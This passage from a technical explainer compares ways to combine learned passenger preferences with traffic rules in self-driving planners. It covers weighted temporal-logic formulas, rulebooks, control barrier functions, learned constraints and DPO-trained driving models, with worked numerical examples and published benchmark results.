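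| Driven trajectory | 4C proves nothing here | An accurate vehicle model, accurate perception, a pedestrian who moves as predicted, and small tracking errors |

All three layers depend on the formula, and the one in the 4C experiments shows how easily a formula can miss a hazard. It requires at least two metres between the pedestrian and the car's centre of mass, which the vehicle model uses as the car's position. The published numbers imply that the front axle is about 1.5 metres ahead of that point, and a typical car's bumper is almost a metre ahead of the axle. Unless the software corrects for this, the bumper could touch the pedestrian while the car still satisfies the rule. The formula also contains no speed limit, and the planner allows speeds of up to 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour.

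In the 2025 paper, Karagulle and colleagues say a main limitation is that their method needs experts who can write such formulas. They hope large language models will translate plain descriptions into temporal logic. If a translation were wrong, the proofs would still hold, but they would apply to the wrong rule.

A car's sideways motion depends nonlinearly on its speed and heading, but 4C uses a linear approximation around the state in which the demonstration starts. In the paper's example, the car starts at 0.5 metres per second. If its heading is 0.1 radians (about six degrees) away from the direction of the road, the approximation has it drifting sideways at 0.05 metres per second, whatever its speed. At 10 metres per second, a real car would drift at about 1 metre per second. The approximation is correct for motion straight along the road, so a plan that keeps its distance by braking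 is more trustworthy than one that does so by steering.

The planner checks the rule only at each time step, so the car could break it between checks. Suppose the car passes a pedestrian in a straight line and the planner checks the distance ten times a second. At 10 metres per second, the car moves one metre between checks, so even if it is at least two metres away at every check, it could come as close as 1.94 metres in between. At 30 metres per second, it could come as close as 1.32 metres. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses this problem with trajectories that satisfy the formula at all times.

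4C plans the whole trajectory at once, so it needs to know where the pedestrian will be at every future moment. This matters especially when the car passes before she arrives. If she is seven metres away and walks at 1.4 metres per second, the car has five seconds, but if she starts to run at 3 metres per second, it has only 2.3. It can't plan for everything she might do either, because no controller can keep two metres away from someone who walks up to a stationary car.

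**Perception.** A small error in the measured distance to a pedestrian reduces the safety margin, but failing to detect the pedestrian is much worse. The crosswalk rule in the 2024 letter by Karagulle and colleagues restricts the car only if a pedestrian is present. If the car never detects the pedestrian, that condition is always false, so every trajectory satisfies the rule with infinite robustness, including one that hits the pedestrian. No safety margin in the formula can compensate for this. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) addresses this part of the problem with a synthesis method for systems that perceive their surroundings through neural networks.

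Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that model mismatch may cause the car to drift from the plan and that the formula should hold even then. They offer a tracking controller to address the mismatch and cite earlier work on the problem. 4C itself sets no limit on the tracking error, and the researchers don't report whether the replayed drives in the pilot still satisfied the rule.

Robustness could protect against differences between the plan and the drive. If no margin in the formula changes by more than 0.5 between the two, the unweighted robustness can't change by more than 0.5 either, because it is calculated from minimums and maximums, which never change by more than the largest change in their inputs. A plan with a robustness above 0.5 would then still be lawful on the road. 4C requires only a robustness above zero, so its plans may leave a margin of just a centimetre.

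Mehdipour and colleagues include a buffer of this kind in their synthesis problem, but they apply it to the weighted score. With learned weights, the size of the buffer would depend on the user's preferences. If the score is the weight times the margin, a required score of 0.15 means a margin of half a metre for a user whose gap weight is 0.3 and 17 centimetres for a user whose gap weight is 0.9. Applying the buffer to the unweighted formula is safer because the buffer is then the same for everyone.

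### When every option breaks a rule

Sometimes no lawful trajectory exists. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 7 metres ahead of its bumper, the car stops 75 centimetres from her even if it brakes at once. Unless it has room to swerve, it cannot obey a rule to stay 2 metres away from her.

The first synthesis problem, which only maximises the weighted robustness, still returns a trajectory in such a case. All the scores are negative, and the learned weights determine which violation counts as the least bad. An illustrative calculation, not taken from any of the papers, again uses the rule "the gap is at least 2 metres and the speed is under the limit", with weights of 0.3 on the gap and 1 on the speed. A trajectory that is half a metre too close scores 0.3 × −0.5 = −0.15, and one that is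 half a metre per second too fast scores 1 × −0.5 = −0.5. The solver returns the trajectory that is too close because its score is higher.

Among lawful trajectories, the low weight often made the gap decisive, so these weights represent a user who likes a wide gap. Among violations, the same low weight gives a short gap the smallest penalty. If the gap is to a pedestrian, the solver ranks passing 34 centimetres away (a score of −0.498) above exceeding the speed limit by half a metre per second, which is less than 2 kilometres per hour. The user compared only lawful trajectories, so none of their answers expressed a preference about which rule to break first.

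The more complex formula of Mehdipour and colleagues, which uses different factors for positive and negative margins, does not have this problem. Shares of 77 per cent for the gap and 23 per cent for the speed rank lawful trajectories exactly as the weights of 0.3 and 1 do, but they reverse the order of the two violations:

| Violation | Score with plain multiplication | Score with the formula of Mehdipour and colleagues |
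|---|---|---|
| Gap half a metre too short | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| Speed half a metre per second too high | −0.50 | −0.12 |

The second ordering is more sensible, but it is still a by-product of the user's comfort preferences. In one of Mehdipour and colleagues' examples, by contrast, someone specifies the priority in advance. A car must reach its destination, but an obstacle blocks its lane, so it has to either drive through the blocked area or leave the lane. It leaves the lane because avoiding the blocked area was specified as more important.

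A learner could instead ask people to compare violations. In their 2026 paper, Karagulle and colleagues show that weights can reorder unlawful trajectories among themselves, as well as lawful ones. Soundness ranks every lawful trajectory above every unlawful one, so three lawful and two unlawful trajectories allow at most 12 of the 120 possible rankings. Reaching all 12 requires a formula that can reorder each group separately. The two-part rule above cannot do this because the same ratio of weights determines the order in both groups.

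By contrast, 4C's second problem requires positive robustness, so if every trajectory breaks the rule, it has no solution and the user's weights can't influence which violation the car commits. According to *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), control synthesis usually reports failure when it can't satisfy the whole specification. The paper proposes satisfying the most important parts instead. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) also ranks the rules.

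A moving car can't just report failure, though, and 4C does not specify what it should do instead. The designer has to add a fallback, such as braking as hard as possible or following a fixed ranking of the rules. The fallback should not depend on weights learned from questions about comfort.

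## What other ways are there to combine preferences with traffic rules?

A fixed ranking of rules, with the user's taste at the bottom, can specify how a car should drive in general as well as provide a fallback for emergencies. Designers can also enforce the rules in the controller, infer them from people's answers, or build them into the training data of a driving model. The strength of the guarantee depends mostly on whether the software checks the rules when the car picks a trajectory or only during training.

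### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) call such a ranking a rulebook. They developed it for the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, and zero means full compliance. For a speed limit, the function could be the time the car spends above the limit. For a collision with a person, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so a car that can't avoid the collision would still brake to soften it. No outcome counts as infeasible, so a rulebook can rank the options even when all of them violate some rule.

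One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates less. When the priorities form a single list, this works like alphabetical order. The outcome that violates the top rule less is better, and if the two tie on that rule, the same comparison applies to the next rule, and so on. Violating a lower rule less therefore can't make up for violating a higher rule more.

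A small case shows how this differs from weighting. Censi and colleagues describe a car that can't stop before an obstacle but could swerve across a double line into an empty lane. The numbers here are made up:

| Trajectory | Collision energy (kJ) | Time across the line (s) | Weighted cost (10 per kJ, 1 per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Short swerve | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Long swerve | 0 | 12 | 12 |

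With these weights, the short swerve scores better than a collision, but the long swerve scores worse. Raising the weight on collisions to 100 only moves the break-even point from 10 seconds to 100. A rulebook that ranks collisions above line-crossing puts both swerves ahead of the collision, however long they last.

Ranking has the opposite weakness. If the long swerve reduced the collision energy only from 1 to 0.999 kJ, the rulebook would still rank it higher, although hardly anyone would think the difference worth 12 seconds on the wrong side of the road. A designer can avoid this by ignoring differences below some threshold, but then has to choose the threshold.

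If each rule is either kept or broken, suitable weights can reproduce a ranking exactly. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving systems, gives each rule a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules below it. In its four-rule example the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together. Fixed weights can't reproduce a ranking exactly when a violation can grow without limit, as the time across the line can.

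### Where the user's taste fits in a rulebook

Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule with lower priority than all the others never reverses an existing preference. A designer could therefore learn a Bradley-Terry score from a user's comparisons and add it as the lowest-priority rule, after converting it so that a higher score counts as a smaller violation. Lawful trajectories all have zero traffic-rule violations, so the learned score would rank them, and every lawful trajectory would still rank above any unlawful one.

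This gives the same protection as the simple filter that Karagulle and colleagues didn't test, and it can represent the same lawful preferences. It also ranks violations when every option is unlawful.

However, the user's taste matters only when two trajectories tie on every rule ranked above it. One of the rules in ScenicRules adds up the car's distance from the centre of its lane over the whole drive. Two trajectories almost never have the same total, so the user's taste would almost never matter if it ranked below this rule.

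Censi and colleagues also suggest learning some of the rules' parameters from data, such as the minimum distance from an obstacle, so that the car adapts to the local driving culture. They argue that even adversarial data could not compromise safety, because the safety rules stay at the top. This is true of the rules at the top, but the minimum distance also affects safety. Bad data could shrink it to a few centimetres, and a car obeying the rulebook could then hit an obstacle because of a small sensor error.

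Someone also has to choose the order of the rules. If an obstacle blocks the car's lane and there is oncoming traffic beyond the double line, the car will collide with something whether it stays in its lane or swerves. Censi and colleagues show how a rulebook can make the car stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, by giving avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding those that others cause. Ideally, they say, national regulations would set such priorities after a public debate.

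### Comparing rankings with people's judgements

*The Reasonable Crowd*, a dataset that Helou and colleagues published in 2021, lets researchers test whether a ranking matches what people consider good driving. It has 92 traffic scenarios, each with several possible trajectories for the car, and annotators compared pairs of trajectories and chose the one they preferred. For one pair, eight annotators preferred one trajectory and two preferred the other. Helou and colleagues compared these choices with predictions from two standard learners and from a rulebook combined with a decision tree.

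Chang and colleagues later used the same scenarios to test their own hierarchy. They wrote 19 rules and sorted them into seven groups. The five groups in the test were, from the top, safety-critical rules, road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, social interpretability (driving in a way others can predict) and precautionary measures. They combined the annotators' answers with a Bradley-Terry model to get one crowd preference per pair, then counted how often each model agreed with it:

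| Model | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree (Helou and colleagues) | 78.4 ± 2.8% |
| Logistic regression (Helou and colleagues) | 79.1 ± 2.5% |
| ScenicRules hierarchy | 80.9 ± 1.8% |
| ScenicRules hierarchy with tuned thresholds | 81.8 ± 2.0% |
| Random forest (Helou and colleagues) | 82.3 ± 2.4% |

The differences are about as large as the variation across repeated splits of the data, so the table doesn't establish a best model. It shows that a handwritten ranking, with no training on these scenarios, can do about as well as learners trained on them.

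The median annotator agreed with the aggregate preference about 84 per cent of the time, and Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining 20 per cent gap to such variation between people. The figure is a useful benchmark, but a model could match the aggregate more often than any single annotator does, because the aggregate averages out individual quirks.

The 84 per cent figure also matters for personalisation, because it means a typical annotator disagreed with the crowd on about one pair in six. Some of these answers were probably careless, but others must reflect differences in taste, which a single rulebook for everyone can't capture. The test also omitted the rules on progress and passenger comfort, on which users would probably differ most, because the dataset didn't support them.

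Chang and colleagues then let the order of the groups vary between scenarios. They kept the safety-critical rules at the top and searched for the order of the other four groups that best fitted the annotators' preferences. Agreement rose to about 86 per cent. Four groups have 24 possible orders, and the researchers do not describe any held-out pairs, so some of the gain may come from overfitting to individual scenarios.

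In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. Under the standard order, swerving to keep a distance from them ranked higher, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. The tuned rulebook therefore ranked predictable driving above keeping a distance. This correction is sensible, but the same procedure could also demote road compliance, the rules about staying on the correct side of the road. To guarantee lawful driving, a designer would have to fix the position of every legal rule, not just the safety-critical ones.

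The wording of the rules also affected the results. When Chang and colleagues checked whether the centre of the car, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's choice changed for 69 pairs and agreement fell from 81.0 to 79.0 per cent.

A rulebook ranks outcomes, but a planner still has to find good ones. Chang and colleagues used their rulebook to search for failures in two simulated driving agents that had no rulebook built in. The agents broke at least one rule in 77 to 99 per cent of drives, depending on the agent and the type of scenario, though these drives came from a search for violations.

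### Enforcing the rule in the controller

A designer can also learn the preference score freely and have the controller block any command that would break a rule. A common tool for this is the control barrier function. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains it in terms of a safe set, which contains all the states that count as safe. The designer writes a function $h$ that is zero or more inside this set and negative outside it. In a simple version, the controller allows only commands that satisfy

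$$\dot h\ \ge\ -k\,h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $k$ is a positive number. The closer the car gets to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly $h$ is allowed to fall, and at the edge it cannot fall at all. A car that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, which is called forward invariance.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and must stay at least 2 metres away from it. The car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. If $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $v$ the speed, a suitable function is

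$$h=d-2-\frac{v^2}{16}$$

The last term is the braking distance, which is 6.25 metres at 10 metres per second. The condition on $\dot h$ then limits the acceleration $a$ to

$$a\ \le\ 8\left(\frac{k\,h}{v}-1\right)$$

When $h$ reaches zero, the limit is −8, so the car has to brake as hard as it can. The value of $k$ determines how early it must start to brake:

| $k$ (per second) | Distance at which a car doing 10 m/s must start to brake |
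|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 m |
| 1 | 18 m |
| 2 | 13 m |

A cautious user could have a small $k$ and a brisk user a large one, and the car would stay at least 2 metres away for both. Any positive $k$ protects the same safe set, much as any positive weights leave unchanged whether a weighted formula is satisfied. If the user's preferred command already satisfies the condition, the controller doesn't change it. Otherwise, the controller makes the smallest change needed to satisfy the condition.

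Controllers with strong safety guarantees often behave too conservatively, and finding a better trade-off between safety and performance usually takes an expert. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) combine barrier functions with preference learning, which they use to find the trade-off instead. They demonstrated the method on a four-legged robot, in simulation and on hardware, so whether it would suit car passengers is an open question.

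The guarantee requires a valid barrier function. The simpler choice $h=d-2$ would not work in the example, because its rate of change depends on the speed but not on the acceleration, and the controller can only command acceleration. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022) point out in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* that a valid function is difficult to construct for systems of this kind and for complicated constraints. However, it is usually possible to find a conservative function that covers only part of the safe set.

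A conservative function limits personalisation because it forbids some lawful driving that a user might like. Dai and colleagues train a neural network to recover more of the safe set. The resulting controller has no safety guarantee during training, so they add another controller to keep the system safe until then. They tested this on two simple systems, neither of which was a car.

Barrier functions suit rules that must hold at every moment, such as keeping a gap or obeying a speed limit. A stop sign is more difficult because the car must stop before it crosses the line. A barrier function with a fixed safe set can keep the car behind the line, but it can't express that the car may cross only after stopping. The designer would have to change the safe set once the car has stopped, or combine the barrier function with a temporal formula.

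If a pedestrian steps out too close to the car, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. The controller in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019) then permits a violation but penalises it very heavily, so the system leaves the safe set by as little as possible. The user's preferences therefore have almost no influence on this fallback.

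### A controller that learns from emotions

Mo and colleagues use a simulated three-lane motorway to test a freely learned score with separate safety checks. The score has weights for speed, motion sickness and acceleration. To infer a simulated passenger's preferences, the software computes an emotion score at every moment and assumes the passenger prefers the drive with the higher average. For one of the three passengers, the emotion score is the car's speed.

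The system handles collision risk in two places. The planner adds a penalty when the predicted time to a collision falls below five seconds. Learning can't change the weight of this penalty, but the planner can still choose a riskier plan if it is faster. A separate safety supervisor then checks the first 1.5 seconds of the plan. If the car would leave the road or get too close to another vehicle, the supervisor picks the safe command from a fixed list that changes the car's speed and direction least. If none is safe, it picks the command that delays the predicted violation longest.

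No collision occurred in 2,304 one-minute learning drives or in 1,188 evaluation drives. The supervisor intervened in 1.6 per cent of the control steps during learning, or about four steps per drive. Even if all the learning drives were independent, these results would be compatible with a collision about every 13 hours. The evaluation drives add less evidence than the same number of independent drives would, because they reuse the same few starting conditions. When Mo and colleagues repeated the learning without the acceleration weight, one collision occurred in 2,304 drives.

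They state that the supervisor gives no formal guarantee, since it relies on predictions of how other vehicles will move. These predictions are unusually good in the simulation because the planner predicts traffic with the same model that controls it, a standard model of how drivers follow the car ahead. Real drivers would be harder to predict.

The emergency measures also broke the car's normal limits on motion in 106 control steps. In 90 of these, the planner had failed and the software used a simple substitute plan, and in the other 16 the supervisor intervened. The limit on sideways acceleration was 2.2 metres per second squared, but the car reached 11.7. Ordinary tyres usually can't grip well enough for that, so a manoeuvre that avoids a collision in this simulation might fail on a real road. Mo and colleagues conclude that the limits must also apply to the substitute plan and the supervisor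 before anyone tries the system in a real car.

One passenger illustrates why a hard limit doesn't belong in a weighted sum. She likes speed but reacts very badly once her motion sickness passes a threshold. With the learned weights, the car stayed below the threshold in three of her four evaluation drives at the highest susceptibility and crossed it for almost eight seconds in the other. Her average emotion score fell from 0.7 to −33. The weights penalized motion sickness but set no limit on it. The supervisor checks for collisions and road edges but not for traffic rules in general, so it would need further checks to ensure lawful driving.

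### Learning the limit itself

All these methods need someone to write the rule down. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) deals with safety requirements that nobody can state precisely. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. In safe reinforcement learning, it must also keep the expected total of a separate score, called the cost, below a limit. The paper's method learns both the cost and the limit from people's judgements.

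Their annotators compare trajectories in pairs and also label each one as safe or unsafe. The learner fits a cost $C$ to the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry model, in which a lower cost makes a trajectory more likely to win. A Bradley-Terry score normally has no meaningful zero, but the labels supply one. The learner treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit, whose cost is zero:

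$$P(\text{safe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{C}}$$

A trajectory with a negative cost is therefore probably safe, and one with a positive cost is probably unsafe.

A learner can rank drives correctly and still underestimate their danger. Suppose that nine of ten drives are safe, with a true cost of −1 each, and the tenth ends in a crash with a cost of 20. The average is 1.1, which is above the limit of zero. A learner that gives the crash a cost of only 3 ranks and labels all ten drives correctly, but its average is −0.6, so the system would accept this way of driving. Li and colleagues argue that real costs often have rare, very large values because one unsafe event tends to lead to others, while Bradley-Terry models tend to produce a more symmetrical spread.

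Their remedy, the "dead zone", requires unsafe trajectories to have a cost above some positive number $\delta$ instead of just above zero. In the ordinary method, training almost stops raising an unsafe trajectory's cost once that cost reaches 3, because the upward push is then only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\delta=3$, the push at the same point is 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone makes high costs more common than the ordinary method does. This corrects the error in the right direction, but they don't prove that the learned costs equal the true ones. If $\delta$ is too large, the system may become needlessly cautious.

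They report that their method matched the true safety requirements better than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. Still, it can't guarantee safety in advance. The learned cost may be wrong in situations no annotator has judged. And because the limit applies to the average cost, many safe drives can offset a rare bad one. If the crash in the example had a true cost of 8, the average would be −0.1, and the system would satisfy the limit while crashing in one drive out of ten.

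A further problem for traffic rules is that the limit depends on the annotators' opinions. If they label careful rolling stops as safe, the learned limit will allow the car to roll through stop signs. There is little reason to infer a rule from users that is already written in law. The method is more useful for requirements that the law leaves vague, such as when overtaking becomes alarming, and a designer could use it alongside written rules.

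### Putting the rule into the training data

Many recent driving models compute a trajectory directly from camera images and other inputs, without a separate check of the rules. They first learn to imitate human driving. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey the methods that researchers use to improve such models afterwards. One group of methods trains the model on pairs of trajectories, mainly through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers first developed for language models. DPO minimises

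$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^w)}{\pi_{ref}(y^w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^l)}{\pi_{ref}(y^l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to trajectory $y$, and $\pi_{ref}(y)$ is the probability it gave before this training. The preferred trajectory is $y^w$, the rejected one is $y^l$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model again. A trajectory's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the model has made it. If $\beta=0.1$ and the model doubles the probability of the preferred trajectory while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. The model can always reduce the loss further by making the rejected trajectory less probable, but it never has to make it impossible.

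According to Yang and colleagues, the choice of pairs is the central decision in these methods. Some researchers have an AI model generate the pairs, and others build them from moments when an expert took over from the automation. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, use recorded human driving and a simulator's safety score, so their preferences aren't a user's answers at all. Their model chooses among 8,192 typical trajectories. The simulator scores each of them with the formula

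$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}$$

where $NC$ stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, $DAC$ for staying in the drivable area, $EP$ for progress, $TTC$ for time to collision and $C$ for comfort. If either of the first two is zero, the whole score is zero, so comfort and progress can't make up for it. The remaining three can offset one another.

Shang and colleagues first train the model to favour trajectories that are similar to the human driver's and have a high safety score. The safety score counts for much more. A trajectory with a safety score of 0.5 ranks below one with a score of 0.9, even if it is a hundred times more similar to the human's by their measure. They then use DPO to teach the model to distinguish safe driving from driving that only looks human. The preferred trajectory is the best of 1,024 sampled from the model. The rejected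 one has a safety score below 0.3 but is otherwise as close as possible to what the human did.

They measured the results on about 12,000 test situations from NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates four seconds of driving from real recordings:

| Training | Score for avoiding at-fault collisions | Score for staying in the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 97.6 | 91.2 |
| Safety score only | 95.3 | 97.3 |
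| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Both, followed by DPO | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| Human driver, for comparison | 100 | 100 |

DPO reduced the shortfall on both measures by a little under a third. If each situation counts as a pass or a fail, the final model still caused a collision in about 180 of the 12,000 situations and left the drivable area in about 230. Training on the safety score alone produced more collisions than training on human driving alone, and Shang and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to aggressive driving. Adding a rule to the training therefore doesn't ensure that the model follows it, even when the model trains on the rule alone.

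NAVSIM is also an easy test, because other road users don't react to the car and the model plans only once. In Bench2Drive, a simulation in which other road users do react, a drive succeeds only if the car reaches its destination in time without breaking a traffic rule. DriveDPO succeeded on 31 per cent of routes, compared with 30 per cent for the best older method in the same test. The best model in Yang and colleagues' survey reached 74 per cent. Some failures may be delays rather than violations, but none of these rates comes close to a guarantee.

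Safety in DriveDPO also doesn't require obeying traffic law, since the score has no term for speed limits, stop signs or red lights. A later version of NAVSIM added terms for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed score can't capture every risk and that the quality of their preferences is limited by the simulator's rules.

*PrefDrive* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO to fine-tune a large language model for driving, with traffic rules among its goals. The training data are 74,040 sequences annotated with preferences such as keeping a safe distance and accelerating smoothly. In the CARLA driving simulator, this fine-tuning improved the completion of navigation tasks by 8.5 per cent and reduced traffic-rule violations by up to 28.1 per cent, so about 72 per cent of violations remained even in the best case.

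The figures for DriveDPO and PrefDrive are statistical estimates of how often a model breaks a rule in situations like those in the test, so they can't rule out a violation in the next situation. The soundness proof for weighted formulas doesn't depend on test cases.

A designer can also check trajectories after the model is trained. Yang and colleagues describe methods that sample several trajectories from a trained model and use a separate scoring program to pick the best. If that program evaluates a formal traffic rule, it can reject every unlawful trajectory, as the simple filter would. But this helps only if the model has produced at least one lawful trajectory, and the car has little time to generate more. Preference training could make lawful candidates more common, while the final check would guarantee that any trajectory it selects is lawful.

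The methods also differ in the human data they need:

| Method | Place of the rule | Guarantee | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula | Inside the user's score | No unlawful trajectory scores higher than a lawful one | A dozen to fifty comparisons per scenario so far |
| Rulebook | Above the user's taste in a ranking | No gain on a lower rule offsets a loss on a higher one | None for hand-written rules; comparisons for taste or priorities |
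| Control barrier function | In the controller | The car stays in the safe set if the function is valid and the vehicle model and measurements are accurate | Preferences about the system's behaviour |
| Preference-adaptive controller | In a planning penalty and a check before each command | None; no collisions in the full system's simulated drives | Emotion scores, so far only simulated |
| Inferred constraint | In a learned cost | None in advance | Comparisons and safety labels |
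| DriveDPO | In the training targets and preference pairs | None; fewer collisions on average | About 103,000 samples of recorded driving, but no user answers |
| PrefDrive | In the preference data | None; up to 28.1% fewer violations in simulation | 74,040 annotated sequences |
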